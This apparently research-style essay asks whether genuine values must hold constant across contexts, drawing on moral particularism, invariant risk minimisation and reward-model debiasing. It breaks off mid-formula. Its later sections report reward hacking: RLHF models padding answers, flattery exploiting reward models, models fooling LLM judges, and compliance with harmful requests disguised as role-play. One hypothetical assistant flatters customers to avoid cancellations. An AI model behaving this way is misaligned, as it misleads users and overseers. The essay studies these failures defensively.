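# Must a genuine value have the same influence in every context?

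## Four things that could stay constant

Moral philosophers and the engineers who train AI systems both need ways to tell a genuine value from something that merely resembles one. A common test is whether it stays constant across contexts. By this test, someone who values honesty tells the truth to strangers as well as friends, while someone who tells it only when the boss is listening probably values the boss's good opinion. Machine-learning researchers have built algorithms on a similar idea, which keep the statistical links that hold across many sources of data and discard those that don't. Moral particularists, who doubt that morality depends on general principles, think the idea fails for moral considerations, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another.

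Much of this disagreement depends on what should stay constant. Suppose an AI assistant reviews two drafts. An editor sends an article, and the assistant replies that the argument collapses halfway through and the last three pages should be cut. A man whose father has just died sends a eulogy with the same fault, and the assistant replies that the opening is lovely and the later part would be stronger if it were shorter. Did the assistant's honesty change, or only the way it applied that honesty?

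A *consideration* is a feature of a situation that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that someone made a promise or that the action would cause pain. The *context* is everything else in the situation, including how somebody describes it. A *value*, as used here, is something an agent treats as mattering for its own sake, and it shows in which considerations the agent counts and how it counts them. (Psychologists use the word differently, as do proponents of shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms an agent's goals.) A *proxy* is a feature that has accompanied what somebody values in the cases seen so far but is not itself the thing valued. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and an outcome that predicts in some settings but fails in others because the feature does not produce the outcome.

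Bluntness is a proxy for honesty. Someone who had studied only the assistant's exchanges with editors might confuse the two, since the frank reviews in that sample are also the blunt ones. Measured by bluntness, the assistant's honesty fell sharply between the editor and the friend, but it stayed constant when measured by whether each writer came away knowing that the ending was too long. A fixed standard can call for different conduct in different cases. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen borrows an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the principle that teachers should set work that suits each student's level of ability. A teacher who follows it will give different work to nearly every student.

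### Pleasure and cruelty

Honesty is hard to quantify, so a simpler case is more useful here. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes a man called Tyler who tortures a cat for fun. The pleasure an action would bring someone is usually a reason to do it, but Tyler's pleasure seems to be a reason against torturing the cat. Particularists have used many examples like this.

Give each act a moral score V, and call the act right if the score is above zero and wrong if it is below. Let p be 1 if the act gives pleasure and 0 if it does not. Let c be 1 if the act is cruel, so that any pleasure in it is pleasure taken in cruelty, and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that

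V = 2p − 5c − 4pc.

The numbers are invented and only their pattern matters. There are four possible cases:

| | Not cruel (c = 0) | Cruel (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No pleasure (p = 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Pleasure (p = 1) | 2 | −7 |
| Difference that pleasure makes | +2 | −2 |

Pleasure adds 2 to the value of a harmless act and subtracts 2 from that of a cruel one. The reversal comes from the last term, −4pc, which is zero unless pleasure and cruelty occur together. Cruelty therefore enters the formula both as a consideration in its own right, worth −5, and as a *modifier*, a fact that changes the force of another consideration. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant with the same structure, on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when that person is vicious.

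One thing that could stay constant is the verdict. A *constant verdict* means that the same action is right in every context (or, for a prohibition, wrong in every context). In this small moral world, cruel acts have a constant verdict because they score −5 or −7, both of which make them wrong. Acts that give pleasure score 2 or −7, so their verdict varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses "absolute" for principles that fix verdicts, such as the principle that breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever else can be said for it.

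A single consideration, as opposed to a whole act, has a *constant weight* if it counts in the same direction and by the same amount in every context. Classical utilitarianism, as Berker sets it out, uses constant weights. Pleasure always counts in favour of an act and pain always counts against it, each in proportion to its amount, and the right act is the one with the highest total. In the formula above, neither consideration has a constant weight. Pleasure adds 2 points in some contexts and subtracts 2 in others, while cruelty subtracts 5 points when nobody enjoys it and 9 when somebody does.

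Cruelty still has a *constant direction*, meaning that it always counts on the same side, though by varying amounts. This is roughly the position of W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who in 1930 proposed a short list of basic duties such as keeping promises and showing gratitude. On Berker's reading of Ross, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but how heavily depends on the circumstances, and no general rule fixes the amount. Pleasure in the formula lacks even a constant direction, and Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that reasons in general can behave this way.

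The rule for reaching a verdict might also stay constant. A *constant rule* is one function from all the relevant facts to the verdict that holds in every context, even if individual considerations change in force within it. For example, the same formula produced all four scores in the table. It is a single rule even though it treats harmless and cruel acts differently. Berker makes a similar point with a function that adds two natural numbers if both are even and multiplies them otherwise. This is a single function in the mathematical sense because each pair of numbers has exactly one result.

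### What follows from what

If a reason's weight stays constant, so does its direction. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, builds this into his notion of weight, which includes both how much a reason matters and which side it is on. But direction can stay constant while weight changes, as with cruelty's −5 and −9.

Neither of these settles the verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the case of a lie that saves a life. Lying may count against the act as much as it always does, and the act may still be right because saving the life counts for more. We also can't infer much from a constant verdict about the considerations behind it. Suppose that every act in the table also saves a life, and that this adds 10 points to each score. The scores become 10, 12, 5 and 3, so all four acts are right, but pleasure still raises the score of a harmless act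 and lowers the score of a cruel one. Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, accordingly distinguishes principles on which some feature is enough to make an act wrong from principles on which it always counts against an act.

If every consideration has a constant weight, a simple constant rule follows. If we start with an act that has none of the relevant features and add them one at a time, each feature changes the score by its own fixed amount, whatever is already there. The final score is therefore the starting score plus the sum of the weights. Keeling studies a model of this kind in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, where the sign of each weight gives the direction of a reason and its size gives the strength.

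A constant rule does not require constant weights, and Keeling gives a case in which no fixed weights would work. A bomb goes off if exactly one of two switches changes position. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to reach one of the switches, and we should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Suppose x₁ and x₂ represent the two villains, each equal to 1 for success and −1 for failure. We then need weights w₁ and w₂ that make w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ negative whenever panic is uncalled for. If both villains succeed, there is no explosion, so w₁ + w₂ must be below zero. If both fail, there is also no explosion, so −w₁ − w₂ must be below zero. Adding the two conditions gives 0 < 0, which is impossible, so the rule for when to panic is not a weighted sum of the villains' successes, even though it is definite.

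Keeling also gives the obvious reply that the real reason to panic is the coming explosion, which always counts in favor of panicking. We can similarly split pleasure into two considerations, with harmless pleasure worth +2 and pleasure in cruelty worth −2, and count cruelty itself as −5. All four scores stay the same, and every weight is now constant. So a claim that a weight is or isn't constant needs to specify the consideration, and philosophers disagree about the right way to divide up the facts.

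Verdicts alone are also a poor guide to the weights behind them. If we drop the last term and use V = 2p − 5c, the scores become 0, 2, −5 and −3. The harmless pleasure is still the only act that comes out right and both cruel acts are still wrong, but pleasure now has a constant weight of 2, which cruelty outweighs. Väyrynen reports that some critics of particularism think its stock examples show nothing more than this. To tell the two formulas apart, we have to compare the cruel acts with each other. The original formula makes torturing a cat worse when the torturer enjoys it (−7 against −5), while the new one makes it slightly less bad (−3 against −5) because the pleasure still counts in its favour. Most people would probably say the enjoyment makes it worse, but a record of which acts they call right and wrong would not show this.

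Finally, almost everyone in this debate already accepts a constant rule. Particularists and their opponents typically agree on *supervenience*, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. If so, a complete description of a case allows only one verdict, and we can define a function that pairs every complete description with its verdict. Particularists need not deny that this function exists, but they doubt that anyone could write it down. Berker takes them to hold that no finite formula captures how reasons combine, and on the version of particularism that Hicks defends, any strictly true generalisation from plain facts to moral ones would have to be infinitely long.

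### An observer who records only pleasure

Now imagine someone who does not know the formula and tries to learn what matters from data. She sees the score of each act and whether it gave pleasure, but she has no record of cruelty. Suppose that pleasure and cruelty are independent, so that cruelty is equally common among acts that give pleasure and acts that don't. The −5 then lowers both groups' averages by the same amount and drops out of the comparison. If q is the share of acts that are cruel, the average difference that pleasure makes is

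2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q.

Where 10% of acts are cruel, acts that give pleasure average 1.1 and the others average −0.5, so pleasure appears to be worth +1.6. Where 90% are cruel, the averages are −6.1 and −4.5, so pleasure appears to be worth −1.6. Where half are cruel, pleasure appears to make no difference.

If the formula is true, pleasure changes the score of every act in which it occurs, and the first two places differ only in their mix of cases. An observer who compared them would find that pleasure predicts good acts in one and bad acts in the other. By the constancy test, she would wrongly reject it as a spurious correlate.

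A truly spurious feature can produce the same pattern. Suppose that bystanders sometimes laugh, that laughter has no place in the formula, and that none of the acts gives pleasure, so each scores 0 if harmless or −5 if cruel. In one town, 34% of the acts that draw laughter are cruel, against 66% of the acts that don't. The average scores are therefore −1.7 with laughter and −3.3 without it, and laughter appears to be worth +1.6. In the next town the percentages are reversed, and laughter appears to be worth −1.6. An observer with only these averages could not tell laughter from pleasure. The observer can distinguish them only by recording cruelty and looking at cruel and harmless acts separately. Within each group, laughter makes no difference to the score, while pleasure raises or lowers it by 2 points.

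Whether a genuine value must have the same influence in every context therefore depends on what is supposed to stay the same. Pleasure varies in weight and direction, but the rule for how it counts does not change. Cruelty always counts in the same direction, but its weight varies. In the assistant's case, too, some things changed and others didn't. Blunt criticism was right for the editor and would have been wrong for the friend, so the verdict on that act changed. Both times, the fact that a remark would tell the writer something true and useful counted in favour of making it. It may have counted for less with the friend, who had a funeral to get through, but the story doesn't include enough detail to tell. One rule could cover both replies, for instance that the assistant should tell people what is wrong with their work in a form they can take in.

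Constant weight is a strict requirement for a value. It would disqualify promise-keeping as Ross understood it, and cruelty in the formula above. Requiring only a constant rule is far too permissive, because an assistant that was frank with editors and flattered anyone who seemed likely to cancel a subscription would also be following one function from the facts to its replies. Philosophers generally refuse to count the functions that supervenience guarantees as moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the usual reasons: such functions are enormous lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and they explain nothing. Showing that some fixed rule produces the gentle reply to the friend is therefore not enough to defend it. One also has to say which facts about the friend the rule responds to, and why those facts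 should affect how to tell him the truth when the risk of a cancelled subscription should not.

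## Using invariance to separate causes from proxies

One proposed way to tell the facts a rule should respond to from those that merely accompany them is to see what stays the same when circumstances change. In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that an objective fact is *invariant* (unchanged) under all admissible transformations, where a transformation is a change in something like viewpoint, measuring method or place. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates this account with special relativity. Two observers who move past each other at high speed measure different lengths for the same rod, so its length is not an objective fact in Nozick's sense. But they agree on the space-time interval between two events, a quantity that combines the distance and the time between them.

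Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, applies the account to AI. Developers train language models mainly to predict text, so a model learns what is likely to appear in its training data, which may be false. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in the data, the model would repeat it. A person who met this claim in one large source could check it against newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers, and would drop it when they all contradicted it. Lopez-Paz concludes that we should judge a statement by whether it holds across sources, not by how probable it is within one. The sources must be independent, since ten newspapers that copied the same error would all agree.

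### Comparing environments

Statisticians had already turned a similar idea into a method for finding causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts with the full set of direct causes of an outcome Y. If someone interferes with other parts of the system, but not with Y itself, Y still depends on those causes in the same way. This may not hold if the set leaves out some of the causes.

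The method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several *environments*, which are sources of data with their own distributions, such as hospitals, countries or experimental conditions. For every subset of the measured variables, the statistician tests whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in all the environments. The method reports as causes only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, every variable the method reports is a cause. With only one environment, no comparison is possible, so even the empty set passes and the method reports no causes.

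This caution is a strength, but the method is hard to use on data such as photographs. Twenty variables already have more than a million subsets, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything we would want to predict. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that builds its own features from raw data. Their motivating example is a program that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a program can do well by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Grass is then a better clue in the second country than in the first, while the shape of a cow is equally good in both. We lose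 this information if we pool and shuffle the photographs.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a predictor into two parts. The *representation* φ turns an input X, such as a photograph, into features φ(X). The *classifier* w, which is called that even when it predicts a number, turns those features into a prediction. The full predictor w∘φ applies φ and then w, and its risk Rₑ(w∘φ) is its average error in environment e.

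Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the predictor with the lowest average error on all the training data together. IRM adds a constraint:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

such that, in every training environment e, no other classifier v has a lower risk Rₑ(v∘φ).

In other words, if we kept the features fixed and fitted a separate classifier to each environment, the best classifier would be the same in all of them. Background colour fails this test in the cow example, because the best classifier for the second country would give green more weight.

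The constraint has a simple statistical meaning. When we measure error by squared distance, the best prediction from a set of features is the average value of Y among cases with those features. One classifier can therefore be best everywhere only if this average, E[Y | φ(X)], is the same in every environment where those features occur. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for categories, the classifier predicts a probability for each category, so the whole distribution of Y has to match. Lopez-Paz writes this as

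Y ⊥ E | φ(X),

where E is the environment a case came from and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know the features, learning the environment tells us nothing more about Y.

The exact solution is hard to find because each candidate φ requires a search for the best classifier in every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues also gave a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1, so that φ makes the prediction itself, and adds a penalty whenever multiplying all the predictions by a number other than 1 would lower the error in one of the environments. A setting λ controls the size of the penalty, and at λ = 0 IRMv1 is the same as ordinary training.

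### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small regression example, which Lopez-Paz repeats. To make it concrete, let X₁ be the harm an act does, Y how wrong the act is, and X₂ how much people complain about it, all measured from their averages. Suppose that

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N₂, X₂ = Y + N₃,

where the Ns are independent random noise. N₁ and N₂ have variance e², and N₃ has variance 1. The number e differs between environments. Harm produces wrongness and wrongness produces complaints, so complaints are a proxy.

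The best coefficient for predicting Y from a single variable is the variable's covariance with Y divided by its variance. For X₁ this is e²/e² = 1. For X₂ it is 2e²/(2e² + 1), or e²/(e² + ½). If we use both variables, X₁ is a noisy reading of Y with error variance e², and X₂ is one with error variance 1. The best combination weights each reading in proportion to one over its error variance, which gives coefficients of 1/(e² + 1) for X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) for X₂.

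| | Formula | e² = 0.1 | e² = 10 | e² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | e²/(e² + ½) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁, used with X₂ | 1/(e² + 1) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| X₂, used with X₁ | e²/(e² + 1) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the first row is the same in every environment. Ordinary training would still use both variables. At e² = 10, adding complaints to harm reduces the average squared error in predicting wrongness from 10 to 0.91. But if we take the coefficients from e² = 10 to a less noisy environment with e² = 0.1, the error is 0.83, compared with 0.1 for harm alone. The error grows much larger if somebody interferes with the complaints directly. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment in which X₂ is always a million, where the same predictor would be wrong by about 900,000.

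Using no variables would also give the same rule in every environment here, since the average of Y is always zero. IRM rules this out because it minimizes error among the predictors that meet the constraint. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and here their variance, e², changes between environments. IRM with squared error needs only the averages to match.

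### A constant rule with changing weights

The invariant predictor in this example gives harm a constant weight of 1, but IRM does not generally require constant weights. It requires the rule w, applied to the chosen features, to stay the same as a whole across environments. That rule can be any function of the features, including one in which a feature counts in favour of an act in some cases and against it in others.

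In the pleasure and cruelty example, pleasure seemed to an observer who recorded nothing else to be worth +1.6 in a town where 10% of acts were cruel and −1.6 in a town where 90% were. No single classifier based on pleasure is best in both towns, so IRM rejects pleasure alone. If φ keeps both pleasure and cruelty, the classifier V = 2p − 5c − 4pc fits both towns exactly. IRM therefore accepts the pair, even though pleasure raises the score of acts that aren't cruel and lowers the score of acts that are. Learning the town helps someone who knows only that an act gave pleasure to predict its score, because the town is a clue to whether the act was cruel. It doesn't help someone who already knows both facts.

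This works only if the predictor can represent the product pc. If it can only add up separate weights for pleasure and cruelty, the best weight for pleasure is the average difference pleasure makes, which has opposite signs in the two towns. The pair then fails the invariance test, although both facts are recorded and the rule has not changed. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a similar case in which Y is the square of X. The only linear rule that stays constant there always predicts zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. When the predictor can only add, a test for a constant rule therefore becomes a test for constant weights.

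Cruelty alone may also pass. If half of all acts give pleasure in both towns, harmless acts average 1 and cruel acts average −6 in both. IRM would still select the pair, because the pair predicts every score exactly. The general form of invariant causal prediction would report only cruelty, the one feature in both sets that pass. To detect that pleasure matters too, it would need data from a third town where pleasure is more or less common.

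### Where the method fails

The towns differed in how much cruelty they had but not in how much pleasure, and a similar lack of variation can mislead IRM. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. For example, if 90% of cows and no camels stood on grass in every country, IRM would treat grass as an invariant feature.

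Selecting for invariance can fail to exclude even features that vary if there are too few environments. Suppose that grass is a strong clue to cows in one country and a weak clue in another, while a fence is a weak clue in the first and a strong one in the second. Each clue is unstable, but an equal mixture of the two may be just as informative in both countries. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in a model where stable and unstable features combine linearly, IRM recovers the stable features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, the best solution relies partly on the unstable features, since these carry extra information about the training data. Images may have a great many unstable features, so the required number of environments may be large. Arjovsky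 and colleagues found, however, that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs resembling the training environments and all the features elsewhere. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and it is wrong nearly every time if the unstable features' link with Y has reversed. This is possible because IRM compares environments only on features that occur in more than one of them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the environments in this construction barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them. The proof establishes that the IRM objective allows such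 a predictor, but not how often training would find one.

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem with the practical version. In their example, Y is either 1 or −1, and two clues stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape disagrees with Y in 10% of cases everywhere. Colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other, but in 90% of cases in the test environment. The average test loss (half the squared error) was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. Always predicting zero would give 0.5. The practical version did worst of the three methods because its penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some predictors that rely on colour pass that check in every environment. Adding any number of training environments in which colour disagrees with Y less than 28% of the time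 does not change the result.

Exact IRM can also choose badly when more than one predictor is invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each predict Y by the same rule in every environment, although the pair together does not. The first feature is equally informative everywhere. The second gives no information about Y when it is zero, and how often it is zero depends on the environment. If it is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM picks the second feature because its loss there is lower. In an environment where that feature is almost always zero, the predictor does no better than guessing zero every time, even though the rule relating the feature to Y has not changed.

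These are constructed cases, and experimental results are more mixed. Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The best possible score without colour was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly using results from the test environment, which nobody could do in a real application.

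The advantage largely disappeared on more realistic images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later compared methods on five image datasets and reports an average accuracy of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM. IRM was ahead on two of the five, and most of the gap in the averages came from a single dataset. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, concedes that the evidence for it over ordinary training was limited.

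Newer results on text are more favourable to IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built nine tests by combining three text datasets with three ways a misleading clue can arise. They varied the strength of the clue between two training environments and reversed it in the test. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. In a further test on biographies, the program had to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one after the link with gender had reversed. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

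The gains were much smaller when the clue had some meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, usually putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67% on reviews where the name was misleading, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on reviews without an added name. A weaker penalty gave a slight overall improvement.

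The experimenters knew in advance which clue they wanted the program to ignore, and they designed the environments to expose it. When they made the clue equally strong in both environments, there was no instability for IRM to detect, and it gave the same result as ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier work on whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when researchers used existing genres of text as environments, but more when they built environments around a known bias. So the best evidence for IRM comes from cases where someone had already identified the proxy.

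### Which changes are admissible?

Nozick recognised that his definition is incomplete until we say which transformations are admissible. The length of a rod is invariant under the changes of viewpoint that Newtonian physics allows, so a physicist in 1850 could have called it objective. Relativity introduced different transformations, under which the length varies, so it no longer counted as objective. Nozick thought that scientists revise their lists of objective facts and admissible transformations in light of each other, and that nobody can fix the list of transformations in advance.

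Other philosophers whom Lopez-Paz cites reach similar conclusions. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), argues that picking out the relevant features of a problem already defines the transformations that leave it essentially the same. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), says that calling a relation invariant is incomplete until we specify the changes under which it holds. He thinks a causal relation has to survive some appropriate set of interventions but may break down under others. Striking a match causes it to light, for example, but not under water. If causes need not operate in every context, it would be odd to use an analogy with causes to demand that values do.

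The statistical methods also depend on judgements of relevance. Arjovsky and colleagues count an environment as valid only if it leaves the average of Y, given its direct causes, unchanged. Their link between invariance and causation therefore assumes environments that preserve the causal relation. We may have good reason to think that moving to another country leaves a relation intact before we know exactly what the relation is, so the assumption isn't viciously circular. But a careless choice of environments can make a real cause look spurious. Peters and colleagues therefore allow researchers to split one dataset into environments only by a variable that Y does not affect. Suppose we broke this rule in the regression example and sorted acts by how many complaints they drew. Among equally harmful acts, those with many complaints would be more wrong on average than those with few. Harm would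 then seem to predict wrongness differently in the two groups, and we would wrongly reject harm as a cause.

Lopez-Paz proposes letting a language model suggest the changes. The model would answer a medical question from the perspectives of, say, a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, and then extract what the answers have in common. Lopez-Paz sketches this idea without experiments and notes several limits. Too many perspectives may leave nothing in common, and different perspectives from one model can't reveal an error that runs through all its training data. Some divisions would also discard the wrong things. For example, a model that keeps learning would discard anything new if it treated successive periods as environments.

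The same choice arises for moral considerations. If we treat harmless acts and cruel acts as two environments and look only at pleasure, pleasure fails the test because its effect reverses between them. If the rule may also use cruelty as a feature, pleasure and cruelty together pass. The acts and their scores are identical in both analyses. Suppose an engineer tests the assistant from the previous section by checking whether its replies depend on the draft in the same way for every kind of recipient. If φ contains only facts about the draft, the gentle reply to the bereaved man fails, and so does the flattery of a customer who might cancel. If φ also contains everything about the recipient, both can pass. To accept the gentleness and reject the flattery, the engineer has to include grief in φ and leave out the risk of cancellation. The engineer could not justify that choice from the replies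 alone, however many were recorded.

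## Training reward models and safety behaviour to ignore context

Engineers who train AI assistants make choices like this one when they build a *reward model*, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers usually train it on comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

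P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

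The comparisons record which answer won but not why. Suppose that the longer answer wins 70% of the time because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that used only length would fit these data best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would give a padded answer the same lead. Real reward models use much more than length, but they also learn to favour it. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an ordinary reward model scored 4,000 answers, and the longer ones tended to score higher. The language model then learns to raise its reward by writing longer answers. When Bu, Huo and colleagues trained a model this way in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), its answers became about a third longer. Flattery and attractive formatting can raise rewards in the same way.

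### Who decides what is irrelevant?

One remedy is to name the unwanted feature and stop the score from depending on it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define this goal as *counterfactual invariance*. Let Z be the unwanted feature, such as length, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

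r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody can observe T(z′) directly, since cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually changes its content too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore require only that the scores be statistically independent of Z, a weaker condition that follows from the first condition under their causal assumptions. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins. In a second version, they apply the penalty separately to the answers that annotators preferred and to those they rejected.

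The second version helps if good answers tend to be longer. Suppose 70% of long answers are good, compared with 30% of short ones. A perfect reward model would give long answers a higher average score, and the first version would penalise it for that. If annotators always prefer the good answer, the second version would not, because a good long answer scores the same as a good short one.

To test the method on flattery, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the second to 19.78%. But the user in these prompts had suggested the correct answer and said they weren't sure of it, so the phrase was true. The experiment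 is good evidence that the method can suppress a phrase its designers have chosen, whether or not it should be suppressed.

The second version was not always better. In sorting reviews into positive and negative, it raised accuracy from 71% to 99% on restaurant reviews that mentioned price, but lowered it from 74% to 56% on film reviews that mentioned music. The first version raised accuracy on those film reviews to 88%.

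In this method the designer decides what is irrelevant. A footnote defines the "true" causal relations as those the user believes to be true. For a test of discrimination, Wang, Zhao and colleagues treated race, gender and age as features to ignore, and the better version of the method cut their average measured influence from 0.121 to 0.058. One test question is whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Many people would consider age relevant to that decision and race irrelevant, but the penalty applies to both in the same way.

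*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models to ignore irrelevant features without needing a list of them. A large language model lists the qualities that should make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If the question is about tax law and both answers explain photosynthesis, neither is useful, so the reward model should not favour the longer or neater one.

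Crome's version of the Gemma-2-9B model picked the better answer 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. An ordinary reward model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, scored 82.5%. On the safety questions, Crome scored 87.1% and the ordinary model 77.5%. Crome was also ahead on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrase or the addition of irrelevant code. But with a different base model, Crome scored lower than RRM on the hardest chat questions, at 61.7% against 64.8%.

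Here a language model makes the choice that Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave to the designer. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends on the question and on the qualities that matter, and that this function would stay the same if the annotators changed. This is a constant rule in the sense used earlier, though it allows a quality to count for more in answers to one question than in answers to another.

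CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, learns during training which information should affect the score. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. CausalRM splits this information into a causal part, which alone determines the score, and a non-causal part. A second predictor uses the non-causal part to predict the annotators' preferences, and training adjusts the split to make these predictions inaccurate. Two further terms in the objective limit how much information the causal part holds and ensure that the two parts together preserve the original information.

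This objective can't guarantee that the part called "causal" is actually causal. If annotators like long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The second predictor could use length, so training favours moving it out of the non-causal part and into the causal one. As with invariant causal prediction, data from a single source can't distinguish the causes of a preference from features that are only correlated with it.

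The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues planted a stock opening phrase in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When they tested the reward models on answers that had the phrase at random, planting it had lowered CausalRM's accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt by 1.7 percentage points, and an ordinary reward model's by 11.4. CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions also hardly varied with length. A language model trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of familiar kinds of maths problem correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary model. Perhaps the limit on the causal part removes clues like the planted phrase, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

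### Anchoring safety behaviour

A language model may refuse a harmful request made plainly but comply when the same request is part of a story or role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that safety behaviour should depend on the *intent* behind a request and not on its *context*. They use "context" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean a request's wording, format or disguise. In their notation, a prompt g(z, c) expresses an intent z in a context c. The model's risk in that context, R_c, is its average reward with the sign reversed.

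Answers are easier to grade reliably in some contexts than in others. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but an essay needs a judge, usually another language model, which the model being trained can learn to fool. Wang, Yao and colleagues call the prompts with reliable grading *anchors* and the others *open* prompts.

A simple way to apply the thinking behind IRM is to penalise differences in risk between contexts. With one anchor a and one open prompt o, training would minimise

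½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that R_a is 0.2, R_o is 0.8 and λ is 5. The total is then 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If the model gets worse at the anchor until its risk there is also 0.8, the penalty disappears and the total falls to 0.8. The model has met the demand for consistency by becoming equally bad at both. It would do better still to improve on the open prompt, but that may be harder to learn, and training follows whatever small change lowers the total from where the model is now. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, changes that harm the anchor lower the total once λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), which is about 1.7 here.

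Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), replaces the penalty with

λ(R_o − sg[R_a])².

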